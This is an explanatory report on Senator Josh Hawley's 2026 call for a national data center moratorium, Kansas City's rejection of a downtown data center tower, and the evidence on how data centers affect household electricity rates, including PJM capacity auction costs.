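# Senator Hawley's Call for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium

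## What Hawley called for and the background to it

On November 11, 2026, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for a federal moratorium on data centers. A data center is a building or campus of computer servers with its own power supply and cooling; the largest ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt, in this case on approving or building data centers, that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. Hawley's office wants the halt to last until Congress guarantees that electricity rates will not go up.

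Hawley called for the moratorium in four words of a post on the social network X. In the text reproduced on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page, he asked whether Senate Republicans were trying to work out what to do in the next six weeks, then listed five things they should do: defund Planned Parenthood, the reproductive health organization; put a moratorium on data centers; suspend the federal gas tax; fund rural hospitals; and pass the SAVE America Act, a bill that would require proof of citizenship to register to vote. He gave no reasons or terms for any of them. A spokesperson then told the Washington Examiner that Hawley wanted the halt to last "until Congress passes a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases", as Merino (2026) reported in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*. By early December Hawley had published no bill to enact the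 moratorium, though his office had announced in May a bill to suspend the gas tax.

Merino described Hawley as the first Republican senator to back a federal halt, and the claim looks right if limited to federal action. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, had said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums. Some Republicans in state politics had also backed moratoriums. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had endorsed a national halt eleven months earlier, in December 2025. Davidson's *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (2025) described him as probably the first member of Congress to do so. Leading House Democrats made the same demand six days after Hawley's post, the Times Republican reported in *Some US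 House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

Hawley's six weeks come from the congressional calendar. Republicans had lost both chambers in the midterm elections the week before, but the winners would not take their seats until January 3, 2027. Until then, in the lame-duck session, the outgoing majority still decided which bills reached a vote. Any bill that had not become law by the end of that session would die, and its sponsor would have to start again under the new majority's leaders. Hawley wanted Republicans to take the credit, so he had very little time. Six weeks from November 11 was December 23, about when Congress usually goes home for Christmas.

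Newsweek read Hawley's call as a reaction to heavy Republican losses in both swing states and deep red ones. Merino reported that voters had rejected data centers and supported limits on them through ballot measures, and that winners such as Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat newly elected governor of Texas, had campaigned on reining in their development. The evidence that the issue moves votes is weaker than these results make it sound. Mike Rogers, a Republican who had backed a moratorium, lost his Senate race in Michigan, and people who vote for a candidate with a position on data centers may be doing so for other reasons.

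### Electricity rates and who sets them

Utilities and lawmakers measure the size of a data center in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a million watts, a measure of how fast a building is using electricity at a given moment. The average American home draws a little more than one kilowatt, averaged over a year, so a data center drawing one megawatt around the clock uses about as much electricity as 800 homes, and one drawing 20 MW uses about as much as 16,000. Household meters count kilowatt-hours, which are power multiplied by time. The *rate* is the price of each kilowatt-hour, and the *bill* is the rate times the household's use, plus fixed charges and taxes. A bill can go up while the rate holds steady if the household uses more electricity, for instance in a cold January.

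State governments oversee most of the electricity rates that households pay. In Missouri, the Public Service Commission regulates the rates of investor-owned utilities, including Ameren Missouri, the largest in the state. A utility files its costs with the commission, including power plants, wires, fuel, staff and a return for its shareholders. The commission decides how much of this the utility may collect, then divides the total among households, businesses and very large users, a step regulators call cost allocation. City-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives mostly set their own rates, and the commission has much less authority over them.

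The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales, in which generators sell to utilities that resell the power, and the high-voltage lines that carry power between states. Wholesale costs eventually reach retail rates because state commissions generally let utilities recover what they prudently spend on power. A new data center can therefore affect a household's rate through a state decision about who pays for a substation, or through a wholesale price that no state commission controls. A promise of no rate increases would have to cover both, and Congress has historically left retail rates to the states.

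The spokesperson promised the guarantee to "taxpayers" but almost certainly meant ratepayers, the people who pay regulated electricity prices, because the spokesperson went on to mention rate increases in the same sentence. The two groups are mostly the same people, but their money moves by different routes and different bodies control it. Ratepayers bear the cost when a utility builds a power line for a data center and spreads the expense over everyone's rates, while taxpayers bear it when a government waives a developer's taxes. Hawley has pursued both complaints with separate bills.

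### From the Ameren letter to the moratorium

Hawley's campaign began in October 2025 with a letter to Martin Lyons, chief executive of Ameren Corporation, the parent company of Ameren Missouri. He criticized the company for reportedly pursuing expensive corporate projects while thousands of Missourians faced higher rates and power shut-offs, and asked for its communications on rate increases, disconnections, data center expansion and cost allocation, according to his office's *Hawley Doubles Down on Data Center Concerns* (2025). A week later, in an interview for E&E News' *Josh Hawley jumps into the fray over Midwest power prices*, he said he did not want corporate data centers, for AI or anything else, to "gobble up all of the electricity" and leave other customers with higher rates.

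Hawley's first opponents were Missouri Republicans. Cindy O'Laughlin, who leads the state Senate as president pro tempore, wrote to him that his concerns about utility costs were "misleading". Hawley replied publicly on October 17 that she had told him to stop asking questions, and he added, "Not a chance." He also doubted that data centers bring much economic benefit, which set him against the state's Republican governor, Mike Kehoe, according to KCUR's *As more data centers come to Missouri, Hawley says ratepayers shouldn't foot the bill* (2025).

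At that stage and through the winter, Hawley focused on who should pay for the costs of data centers. President Trump had pledged in January 2026 that the spread of AI data centers would not raise electricity bills, and Hawley set out to write the pledge into law, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). On February 11, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act, which would require data centers to have their own power sources, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026). Later that month, Trump announced a "ratepayer protection pledge" that he had negotiated with tech companies. Hawley called it "terrific", Griffin (2026) reported in *Missouri's Josh Hawley says major tech companies should pay for energy and water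 usage*. Neither the bill nor the pledges would have stopped data center construction. Under the GRID Act, developers could still build if they met its conditions on power supply.

At an Axios event in Washington on March 25, someone asked Hawley about a moratorium. He said that without a guarantee of no increases on electricity bills and no loss of access to water, "local residents are gonna start saying no to all of these data centers" (St. Joseph Post, *Missouri U.S. Senator on data center moratorium*, 2026). On the same day, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York put forward a bill to pause new data centers nationwide (Daly, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Hawley did not go that far in his answer. He predicted that residents would refuse data centers if Congress did nothing, and offered the guarantee as a way to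 avoid those refusals.

Part of the forecast came true in Missouri, Hawley's own state. In July the city of Independence, next to Kansas City, unanimously adopted a 180-day moratorium on new data center and battery storage projects. *'A good start'* (Palmer, 2026) reported that opponents of data centers there wanted it to go further. Developers had proposed at least five data centers along a 30-mile stretch of Interstate 70 west of St. Louis, including Amazon and Google projects on a 5,000-acre industrial site. By the August 4 primary, data centers had come up in nearly every competitive Republican contest for the state Senate, according to The Pitch's *Data center backlash spills into Missouri primaries as GOP candidates demand action*.

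The complaints of those Republican candidates matter for judging Hawley's condition because Congress could guarantee every household's electricity rate without addressing them. The Pitch reports local frustration over tax breaks, secrecy and development pressure, and describes a farmer who expected the loss of some land to raise his fixed costs on his remaining 1,200 acres. In March, Hawley had also asked for a guarantee on water, but his spokesperson's sentence in November does not mention it.

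It also doesn't mention the dangers of AI, although Hawley has been active on those too. Newsweek's scorecard of members of Congress classes him as an AI skeptic, at 2 out of 5. He opened an investigation into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at a Senate hearing he pressed experts on who is liable "when AI goes rogue". On the terms his spokesperson gave, Hawley would let construction resume as soon as the guarantee passed, however fast AI was advancing by then, whereas someone who mainly feared the technology might want a halt in order to slow AI down.

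### The No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act

In September 2026, two months before the call, Hawley introduced the No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act. Merino said the bill was meant to stop major tech companies from getting special tax breaks when they develop in low-income communities. The tax breaks in that description best match those of the federal opportunity zone program. Congress created the program in 2017 to draw private money into poorer areas by cutting the tax on capital gains, the profit from selling an asset such as shares or land.

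Investors can put a capital gain into a fund that invests in the designated zones. If they invest in 2027 or later, they can defer the tax on that gain for five years and then pay it on only 90 percent of the gain, according to Bloomberg Law's *Qualified Rural Opportunity Funds Are Set to Boost US Heartland*. If the fund invests in rural zones, they pay tax on only 70 percent. Someone who sells shares at a profit of $1 million would ordinarily owe $200,000 for that year, at the top federal rate of 20 percent on long-term gains. Investing the profit in an ordinary opportunity fund would reduce the tax to $180,000, and investing it in a rural fund would reduce it to $140,000, due five years later in both cases. The larger benefit is that any gain on the new investment is tax-free if the investor holds it for ten years.

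Rural funds also face a looser renovation rule. A fund that buys an existing property normally has to improve it substantially, but a rural fund has to spend only half as much on improvements. Bloomberg Law singles out very large data centers as the projects most likely to benefit from the rural terms, because they need a lot of capital and very large parcels of land. A program meant for struggling towns could therefore subsidize some of the richest companies in the world, which Hawley's bill appears intended to prevent.

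In an August white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Ron Wyden of Oregon, the committee's senior Democrat, also proposed barring opportunity zone funds from investing in new data centers. He argued that demand is already so strong that developers need no special incentive to build. If he is right, ending the tax break would save the Treasury money but change little about how many data centers are built, so it would do almost nothing for household electricity rates. If some projects do depend on the break, fewer would be built in the zones, but a data center a few miles outside a zone would draw on the same grid. The act addresses the part of Hawley's complaint that concerns taxpayers, but it would not provide the guarantee he wants before the moratorium ends.

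### What Hawley left undefined

The biggest gap is the lack of a clear test for "no rate increases". In a hypothetical case, a household's rate rises from 15 to 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 0.4 cents of the increase coming from storm repairs, 0.3 from higher fuel prices and 0.3 from a power plant the utility built to serve data centers. If the guarantee means that rates may not rise at all, the whole cent breaks it, and no government could keep that promise for long without subsidies. If it means no increases *from data centers*, only the last 0.3 cents counts, but someone has to estimate that figure, and the utility, the developer and consumer advocates will each calculate it differently.

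The second reading is more likely. The summary of the GRID Act that Axios obtained in February promised "no increase in consumer utility prices from data centers", which is nearly the spokesperson's phrase with the missing words restored. That wording leaves open whether a regulator would apply the test before construction, using forecasts, or afterwards, using actual rates. Forecasts of electricity demand are often wrong, and if rates turn out higher in a data center's fifth year, the guarantee would mean little unless someone owed households a refund. It is also unclear whether "consumer" prices include those paid by farms and small shops.

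The spokesperson also did not say whether the GRID Act would count as the "bill of rights". If it would, Hawley has already written the law that would end his moratorium, and Congress could pass it without imposing the moratorium first. As he framed it, Congress would have to act twice, once to stop construction and once to let it resume. Congress would not need the halt if it had the votes for the guarantee, and without those votes the halt would continue indefinitely, unlike the one in Independence, which expires after 180 days whether or not anyone acts. The best argument for asking for both is that a freeze on construction would give tech companies a strong reason to want the guarantee passed. Hawley has not made that argument in the post or through his spokesperson, but it is hard to see another purpose for the sequence.

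He also didn't say what size of data center the moratorium would cover. The term "data center" covers both a server room in a hospital basement and a campus that needs its own power plant, so a halt on all of them would include many buildings that have no visible effect on anyone's rates. The GRID Act applies to facilities that draw 20 MW or more, according to 19FortyFive's *Missouri U.S. Senator Josh Hawley Wants Big AI Data Centers to Build*. Hawley may have the same threshold in mind for the moratorium, and a bill would probably need one.

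Projects already under construction are a harder problem. Newsweek gave its own definition of a moratorium, a pause on "construction, approval or expansion", and the three differ a lot in their effects. If only approvals stop, every project with a permit can continue, so new demand for power would keep arriving for years. Stopping construction sends crews home from half-finished buildings, leaves lenders and suppliers with broken contracts, and invites lawsuits. Expansion can raise demand as much as a new building would, without a new site, if an owner adds a second hall to an existing campus or replaces old servers with ones that draw twice the power. The GRID Act gives existing data centers ten years to move off the grid, but Hawley gave no indication in his November call of how a moratorium would treat them.

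Hawley did not name an agency to enforce the halt, and none is an obvious candidate. FERC regulates wholesale power but has no authority over whether a company may put up a building. No federal office issues a general permit for data centers, so Congress would have to give an agency the power to enforce a halt. Cities and counties now decide on each project through zoning and building permits. Kansas City's council voted unanimously that same week against a 20-story data center near the Quality Hill neighborhood, as Keegan (2026) reported in *Kansas City denies downtown data center*.

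## How Kansas City rejected the downtown data center

The Kansas City Council rejected the data center on November 12, a day after Hawley's post. His call did not cause the vote, although the local television station KSHB put the two events in one headline. The City Plan Commission, which reviews development proposals for the council, had already turned the project down on August 5. A council member for the district had also announced before Hawley's post that he would vote no. He and the district's other council member had objected in July to losing a historic building.

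### The proposal

Revitalization Unlimited, a Miami real estate investment fund, bought the Western Newspaper Union Building at 934 Central Street in December 2025. The building, in the downtown neighborhood of Quality Hill, once housed a company that sold ready-printed newspapers to small publishers, according to KCUR's *Kansas City could get a 20-story data center* (2026). In June 2026 the fund filed plans to demolish it and put up a 20-story, 384-foot tower with about 140,880 square feet of floor space. The project would cost $183 million, according to Udinmwen's *Developer bets $183 million on a downtown 20-story data center* (2026).

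Local reports differ on when the building was constructed and when it was listed on the National Register of Historic Places, the federal list of buildings worth preserving. KCUR and Ingram's, in *Developer Wants to Build 20-Story Data Center Tower*, give 1900 for construction and 2007 for the listing. A news report quoted in *Kansas City Rejects Downtown Data Center Amid Activist Outcry* (2026), a post on the local politics blog Tony's Kansas City, gives the 1920s and 2003. The earlier construction date has more support, but the discrepancy makes no difference to the city's decision. A National Register listing does not by itself stop a private owner from demolishing a building.

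The architects, Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, stacked the servers, cooling and power equipment above a floor of shops on a 0.23-acre lot. They wanted a downtown site because data reaches nearby users faster. That matters for services that have to respond at once, but much less for training AI models, which can happen far from any city. The firm told Dezeen that a later owner could convert the tower to apartments or offices if demand for computing fell (*SOM designs "vertical data center" for Downtown Kansas City*).

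The fund planned to generate electricity inside the building with natural gas fuel cells, independent of Evergy, the area's main electric company, and to keep diesel generators as backup. The architect therefore told residents that the tower would not affect their electricity costs. The water plan was less convincing because, although the cooling system would circulate fluid in a closed loop, which loses little, the architects' diagram also showed evaporative cooling at the top of the tower, which consumes water. The architects estimated that the tower would use 70 percent as much water each year as a typical local golf course. KCUR calculated this as nearly 140 million gallons, which implies that a golf course uses 200 million. That looks far too high for Missouri's climate, so the tower would probably have needed much less than KCUR's figure.

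Steve Austin, the fund's chief executive, estimated that the project could bring Kansas City $20 million to $25 million a year in property taxes, though he said this was not guaranteed. That is 11 to 14 percent of the $183 million cost, far more than a building of that price would normally pay. Austin had included personal property tax, which falls on equipment, so most of the money would presumably have come from servers. Servers lose value quickly, and a tower that failed to attract tenants would have few to tax.

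### How the January zoning change gave the city a say

Until January 2026, a developer could put a data center in nearly any part of Kansas City without the council's approval. The zoning code had no category for data centers and treated them as communications service establishments, like radio studios. Data centers were allowed "by right", so a project that met the written standards needed no special permit, according to KCUR's *Kansas City just changed its zoning* (2026). The city already had about 30 data centers.

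On January 15 the council unanimously changed the code. Data centers of less than 500,000 square feet now need a special use permit to open downtown, and they may not take up more than half of the ground floor near the street. Larger ones, which the code groups with big warehouses as "large format uses", cannot open downtown. Despite its height, the Quality Hill tower counted as a small data center because its floor space was less than a third of the 500,000-square-foot threshold.

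The permit requirement let city officials refuse a data center that they thought didn't suit its site, even if it met every numerical standard. Under the old rules, the fund might not have needed the city's permission to open a data center downtown.

The new code gave opponents less basis for objecting to power and water use. It requires letters from utilities confirming that they can meet a project's demand, but it does not cap that demand. Residents had asked for limits on energy and water use, but city staff left those for later amendments, according to *This Week at City Hall* (2025), a University of Missouri-Kansas City blog. Justin Murray, an architect whose firm designs data centers, told the council that the ordinance would not effectively reduce energy or water use and might send developers, with their construction jobs and taxes, to other cities.

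### The July meeting and the preservation easement

On July 20, more than 80 residents came to a meeting about the tower, and most opposed the project. The Downtown Neighborhood Association, which hosted the meeting, afterwards listed environmental concerns, the unsuitability of the site, the loss of the old building and the "speculative nature" of the project. Speakers feared that the cooling equipment would make the surrounding blocks hotter. One resident complained that the only lasting jobs would be for security guards at $18 an hour.

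Austin did little to reassure them that he was serious about building, saying, "We have no idea if this project's even financeable." The two council members for the district, Crispin Rea and Eric Bunch, came out against the project that month. In a joint statement quoted by Tony's Kansas City in *Council Dudes Fight Proposed Downtown Kansas City Data Center* (2026), they objected that the tower would replace the historic building instead of preserving it. Austin replied that he was willing to work with the city on preservation, Tony's Kansas City reported in *Proposed Downtown Kansas City Data Center Clap Back* (2026).

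On December 31, 2025, a company affiliated with the fund recorded a preservation easement on the building, Sorrell (2026) reported in *Kansas City Killed the Data Center*, an investigation for the Kansas City Defender. A preservation easement is an owner's permanent promise not to demolish a building, made to a nonprofit that can enforce it in court. The fund gave this one to the Barn Group Land Trust, in Georgia. Six months later, the fund asked Kansas City for permission to demolish the building.

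Federal tax law offers a possible reason for doing both. An owner who donates a preservation easement can deduct its value from taxable income. That value is roughly the property's value without the easement minus its value with it, and appraisers base the first figure on the most profitable use the owner could realistically get permission for. If a building is worth $8 million as it stands and $20 million to someone who could replace it with a data center, the easement is worth $12 million, even if nobody intends to build the data center. Architects' drawings, a financing plan and signs of city approval would help an appraiser defend the $20 million figure.

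The fund's investor material caps the deduction at $2.49 for each dollar invested. At that cap, an investor paying the top federal income tax rate of 37 percent would save 92 cents in tax per dollar invested and still own a share of a building that Austin had described as profitable. In 2022, after years of abuse involving rural land, Congress disallowed most easement deductions above 2.5 times a partner's investment, but it exempted certified historic buildings. Nancy McLaughlin, a University of Utah law professor who specializes in these easements, reviewed the documents for Sorrell and said the deal appeared to be a "syndicated conservation easement transaction", a type of tax shelter that the Internal Revenue Service has long fought because of inflated appraisals.

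Austin did not deny that the tower and the deduction were connected. He said the fund was working out what it could build to understand the easement's value, and that it would build something if it did not take the deduction. McLaughlin doubted that he still had that choice. Under the deed, only a court can end the easement, and she thought a side agreement to reverse it would make the gift non-deductible.

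Sorrell is openly hostile to the fund, but he wrote that it may not have broken any criminal law. Even so, the order of events makes it hard to believe that the plan to build was sincere, because a developer who wanted a tower would have had no reason to first sign away the right to demolish the building. Sorrell is less persuasive when he argues that the city's refusal undermines the appraisal. Tax law generally values a gift on the day the owner makes it, and on December 31 a developer could still build a data center by right in most of the city, although the new restrictions were already before the council. Tax returns are confidential, so the public may never learn whether the investors claimed the deduction.

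### The two votes

The City Plan Commission heard the case on Wednesday, August 5, with more than 50 residents in the room. It voted unanimously to deny the application, according to Flores (2026) in *Kansas City officials denied a plan for downtown data center*.

By then the city had received 475 letters against the tower and none in favor, according to Higginbotham's Axios article *KC leaders who courted data centers now want to slow them down* (2026). In late November, the New York Times wrote of "more than 400 letters" over the summer, as quoted in *NYT Celebrates Downtown Kansas City Data Tower Resistance* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026). The two figures are compatible, and the Times was probably rounding down.

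The commission could not end the project itself, because it only makes recommendations to the council. Mayor Quinton Lucas said after the hearing that the fund could still ask the council to overrule the commission, though he called that highly unlikely. But in Edgerton, a small city on the Kansas side of the metropolitan area, the council unanimously approved an $860 million data center that its planning commission had rejected, according to KCUR's *Edgerton approves data center over planning commission's rejection and residents' objections* (2026).

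Revitalization Unlimited was still promoting the tower in October. The appraisal for the tax deduction was due on October 15, but the application continued into November, which fits poorly with the theory that the fund wanted the tower only for the appraisal. But a developer loses little by leaving an application pending.

By November 10, Rea had said he would vote against the tower when it came to the council that week. In a post quoted by Tony's Kansas City in *Council Dudes Restate Opposition Against Downtown KC Data Center* (2026), he wrote that he wanted to preserve the building and provide affordable housing. Two days later, the full council unanimously rejected the project.

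The data center tower's height probably did not bother the council. In February it had passed a development plan for several nearby sites that included a 26-story tower, according to a February 2026 edition of the UMKC blog. The city had not always been wary of data centers, either. In November 2025 the same plan commission recommended approval for part of a data center campus of about 500 acres in the Northland, the part of Kansas City north of the Missouri River. The item was on the commission's consent agenda, the list of routine items, and received little deliberation, according to a November 2025 edition. Public opinion had hardened by the summer, but the data center tower also had problems that a campus on open land did not.

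This makes the tower an awkward example for Hawley. A building that made all its own electricity would have met the main demand of his GRID Act, and a guarantee against higher electricity rates would have given Kansas City no reason to refuse it, but the city still did. Hawley predicted in March that residents would start rejecting data centers. Residents of Quality Hill did, but mostly over things that his guarantee would not change.

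### Data center politics around Kansas City

Local politics had changed considerably since 2025, when Port KC, a public agency that gives tax breaks to developers, approved up to $10 billion in bonds for a Google data center campus in the Northland. The company usually buys this type of bond itself while the agency holds title to the property, so the arrangement lowers the company's taxes without the public lending it money. Google's deal waives 75 percent of the campus's property taxes for 25 years, Higginbotham reported, and Google paid $1.75 million upfront for local workforce programs. By November 2026 Port KC was not considering any data center projects, and its chief executive, Jon Stephens, said that "public opinion is very important".

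Kansas City stopped a downtown data center tower on a quarter of an acre, but companies kept building far larger data centers in the north of the city, with tax relief that officials had already granted. Google's campus is also under construction.

Voters in Independence punished the officials who had granted tax breaks to a large AI data center planned by the company Nebius. The city council approved the tax breaks on March 2 after a meeting of more than five and a half hours, according to KCUR's *Independence gives billions in tax breaks for a massive data center* (2026). They cut the project's taxes by 90 percent for 20 years, saving it more than $6 billion. Residents tried to put the tax breaks on the ballot, but the city refused, and on March 25 a judge sided with the city, KCUR (2026) reported. Before the ruling, supporters had argued that the project would still bring the school district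 more than $463 million over two decades, and that without the incentives the city would lose the money altogether (KCUR, 2026).

Despite that argument, by November voters had removed three of the five council members who approved the tax breaks. Evergy executive Chuck Caisley told Higginbotham that communities should ask developers for benefits such as school funding instead of imposing temporary bans. Independence had obtained a large sum for its schools, but many of its voters still thought the deal was bad.

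Independence and Jackson County, which contains most of Kansas City, then paused new data centers for 180 days each. The county legislature passed its pause on June 22, so without an extension it should end around December 19. Independence's pause began in July and should end in January 2027. Both exempt projects that already had approval, so the Independence pause does not apply to the Nebius data center, over which three council members lost their seats. The pauses give officials time to write rules for future projects, but it is too early to say whether they will do so.

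In November, Lucas told Higginbotham that Kansas City should do the same and pause all new large data centers while it did more research and consulted residents. Shortly before the August hearing, he had said that he was "always interested in welcoming new businesses to town", according to Flatland's *Nick's Picks*. A pause would still require the council to pass an ordinance. KC Data Center Watchdog, a local activist group, wants a permanent citywide ban instead.

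The Kansas City Council could model a data center moratorium on the one it imposed earlier in 2026 on detention facilities not run by the city. *Authenticated Ordinance 260074* (2026) stops building permits, special use permits, zoning changes and other approvals for any such project whose application arrived on or after January 15. A similar ordinance for data centers would need a definition of "large" and a cutoff date, which would decide which developers could continue. A pause that used the 500,000-square-foot threshold in the city's zoning code would not have covered the Quality Hill tower.

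A citywide pause would also not apply outside the city limits. Evergy told Higginbotham that it still had more than 200 applications from data centers seeking power across Kansas and Missouri. A developer that Kansas City turned away could try another town served by Evergy.

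## How data centers raise or lower household electricity bills

Hawley's demand is based on the premise that data centers raise household electricity rates. In most of the country, researchers found little sign of that through 2025, and in some states data centers probably held rates down slightly. The big exception is the grid that PJM Interconnection operates for more than 65 million people between New Jersey and Illinois, where data centers have added billions of dollars to the cost of power. PJM doesn't serve Missouri, which Hawley represents, or Kansas, so the best evidence for his premise comes from outside his state.

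### How bills go up

Utilities usually spread the cost of a new power plant over all their customers, so households may help pay for a plant that data centers made necessary, according to KRPS's *Sen. Josh Hawley wants data centers to build their own power plants*. Ameren Missouri, whose parent company received Hawley's 2025 letter, is building several plants. Ameren executive Ajay Arora wrote in a filing for the Big Hollow projects that the company needed them to serve all its customers reliably, because it would probably add very large users within a few years. Ameren might have built less without those users, but the new plants will also serve homes, which makes it harder to decide how much each group should pay.

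Power plants and power lines typically take several years longer to build than data centers, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report for the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Until the new plants and lines are ready, data centers compete with everyone else for the existing supply. This mismatch in construction times could shift costs to consumers, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University.

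The competition is clearest in PJM's capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in future years. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, based on forecast demand. Every winning plant in an area, including those that opened decades ago, gets the same price per megawatt, so a small shortage can raise the price paid to all of them.

For the year that began in June 2024, the capacity price in PJM's market was $28.92 per megawatt per day. It jumped to $269.92 the next year and has stayed between $325 and $334 in the three auctions since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Capacity for a home that draws two kilowatts when demand peaks would cost about $21 a year at the 2024 price and about $237 at the latest price, $325. High prices should eventually attract new plants, but New Jersey's investigation found that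 investors were holding back because they didn't know how much data center demand would appear or how PJM would change its rules.

Households can also pay for a data center that shrinks, closes or never opens. A utility recovers the cost of a substation over decades, and if the campus it serves uses half the expected power, other customers may have to make up the lost revenue. Lawson and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs analysis from May 2026 that expected only 50 to 60 percent of the data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time. James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, said in November that speculation by developers had inflated the lists of projects waiting for a grid connection, especially in Texas, as Howland (2026) reported in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*.

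In PJM, customers can pay for capacity to serve a data center before it is built, because the demand forecast counts planned projects. About $6.2 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction came from data centers that did not yet exist, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts considerably. PJM had planned to buy an extra 6,800 MW to cover a shortfall, but it may now need as little as 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in Howland (2026), *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

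In November, state ratepayer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

### How bills go down

Many of a utility's costs barely change when it sells more electricity. It has already paid for most of its wires and plants, and it needs roughly the same staff. A large new customer that contributes to those fixed costs leaves less for everyone else to pay. If the utility has enough spare equipment to serve that customer, regulators may be able to cut rates.

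Suppose a utility has to spend $100 million a year on new equipment for a data center, and a million households share equally any shortfall or surplus after the data center pays its bill. If the data center pays $60 million a year, the households cover the remaining $40 million, so each pays $40 more a year. If it pays $130 million, the extra $30 million lowers each household's bill by $30 a year.

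A data center might pay more than the cost of the equipment needed to serve it, because regulators usually also charge it for a share of older wires and power plants. Households would share the gain or loss with other businesses, and the utility's shareholders might keep a surplus until the next rate case.

The $100 million figure is open to argument. If the utility persuades regulators that $30 million of the new equipment benefits everyone, the data center can pay $70 million and appear to cover all its costs, while each household pays $30 more.

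The amount of new equipment also depends on when the data center uses power. Utilities build for the few hours of the year when demand peaks, typically on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights, and have spare capacity most of the rest of the time. A data center that slows its computing or switches to backup generators during those peak hours may need much less new equipment. Lawson and colleagues reported that the forecast for Texas's peak demand in summer 2026 was 3.7 gigawatts below the 2025 peak because grid operators could cut off more data centers in an emergency. But Google has said that it needs high reliability for Search, Maps and cloud customers in fields such as healthcare, which limits how much it can cut back.

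### National evidence through 2025

The most detailed national evidence is in *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), a series of data updates from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. Its researchers worked with the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, to compare prices across states from 2019 through 2025. They found that prices rose mainly because utilities spent more on the grid, mostly to replace aging equipment and make it more resilient. Natural gas prices, recovery from storms and wildfires, and state energy policies also contributed. Prices generally fell in the states where data center demand grew most, though in some of those states they rose or hardly changed.

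On May 12, the Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2026) summarized this work, which it said "did not identify data centers as major influencers of electricity prices in most areas". The CRS did not do a separate statistical study, so its report adds no new evidence to the laboratory's.

The pattern across states does not prove that data centers lower prices. Developers who want power from a local utility tend to choose places where the utility already has plenty, and prices there might have fallen anyway. Some of the comparisons also count all new demand. Residential prices fell in the states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024, according to E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don't do — to electricity prices*, but that growth came from new factories and residents as well as data centers.

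The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that gets much of its funding from utilities, tried to avoid this problem by estimating what rates would have been without data centers. It found that data centers modestly reduced average retail rates between 2015 and 2024, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?*, which calls the study the first to use a causal method on this question. This is better evidence than a comparison of states, but the data end in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025.

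Consultants have reached similar conclusions about the past. *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026), which Charles River Associates wrote for the utilities' trade group, concluded that data centers had not triggered increases in retail rates, with one exception. E3 reviewed more than ten studies and found no evidence that data centers had systematically shifted costs to other customers. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, announced E3's review under the headline *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity Costs* (2026).

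The review itself, E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), more cautiously acknowledges that few quantitative studies exist, that many show only correlations, and that "the risk is not absent". The nonprofit USAFacts also judged a large national effect unlikely through 2025, but found some evidence that data centers had raised residential prices in particular localities (*Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?*).

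### The cost in PJM

Monitoring Analytics estimates the effect of data centers by comparing what a capacity auction cost with what it would have cost without them. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total, or 38 percent, in the July 2026 auction. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent. Both estimates include existing and forecast data centers.

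Household bills rise by much less than 38 percent as a result, because capacity is only a fraction of the wholesale cost of electricity, and wholesale costs are only part of a retail bill (PJM, 2026). From January through July 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour. Without data centers' effect on capacity prices, it would have cost $106.05, or 9 percent less, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, the $10.48 difference adds about $9 to the monthly bill, if its supplier passes on the average cost. If wholesale power makes up half of that bill, data centers account for about 4.5 percent of it.

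The true figure is probably higher, because the 9 percent excludes any effect data centers have on energy or transmission prices, as Utility Dive (2026) noted. Temporary price caps saved customers $13.1 billion over two auctions, by the monitor's estimate, according to Utility Dive.

PJM's wholesale costs rose by $36.96 per megawatt-hour from the first seven months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, but data centers did not cause most of the increase. The electricity itself accounted for $23.96 of it, and capacity for $11.23.

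Monitoring Analytics also broke down the rise in energy prices in the first half of the year. About 35 percent came from fuel and related supplies. Another 45 percent came from a penalty that PJM adds to prices when a power line reaches its limit and no available plant can relieve it. PJM often triggered the penalty by lowering the limits on its lines, and the monitor considers about 94 percent of those cases incorrect. The highest-voltage lines with many limit violations had most of them during Winter Storm Fern in January, when wholesale power averaged $191 per megawatt-hour.

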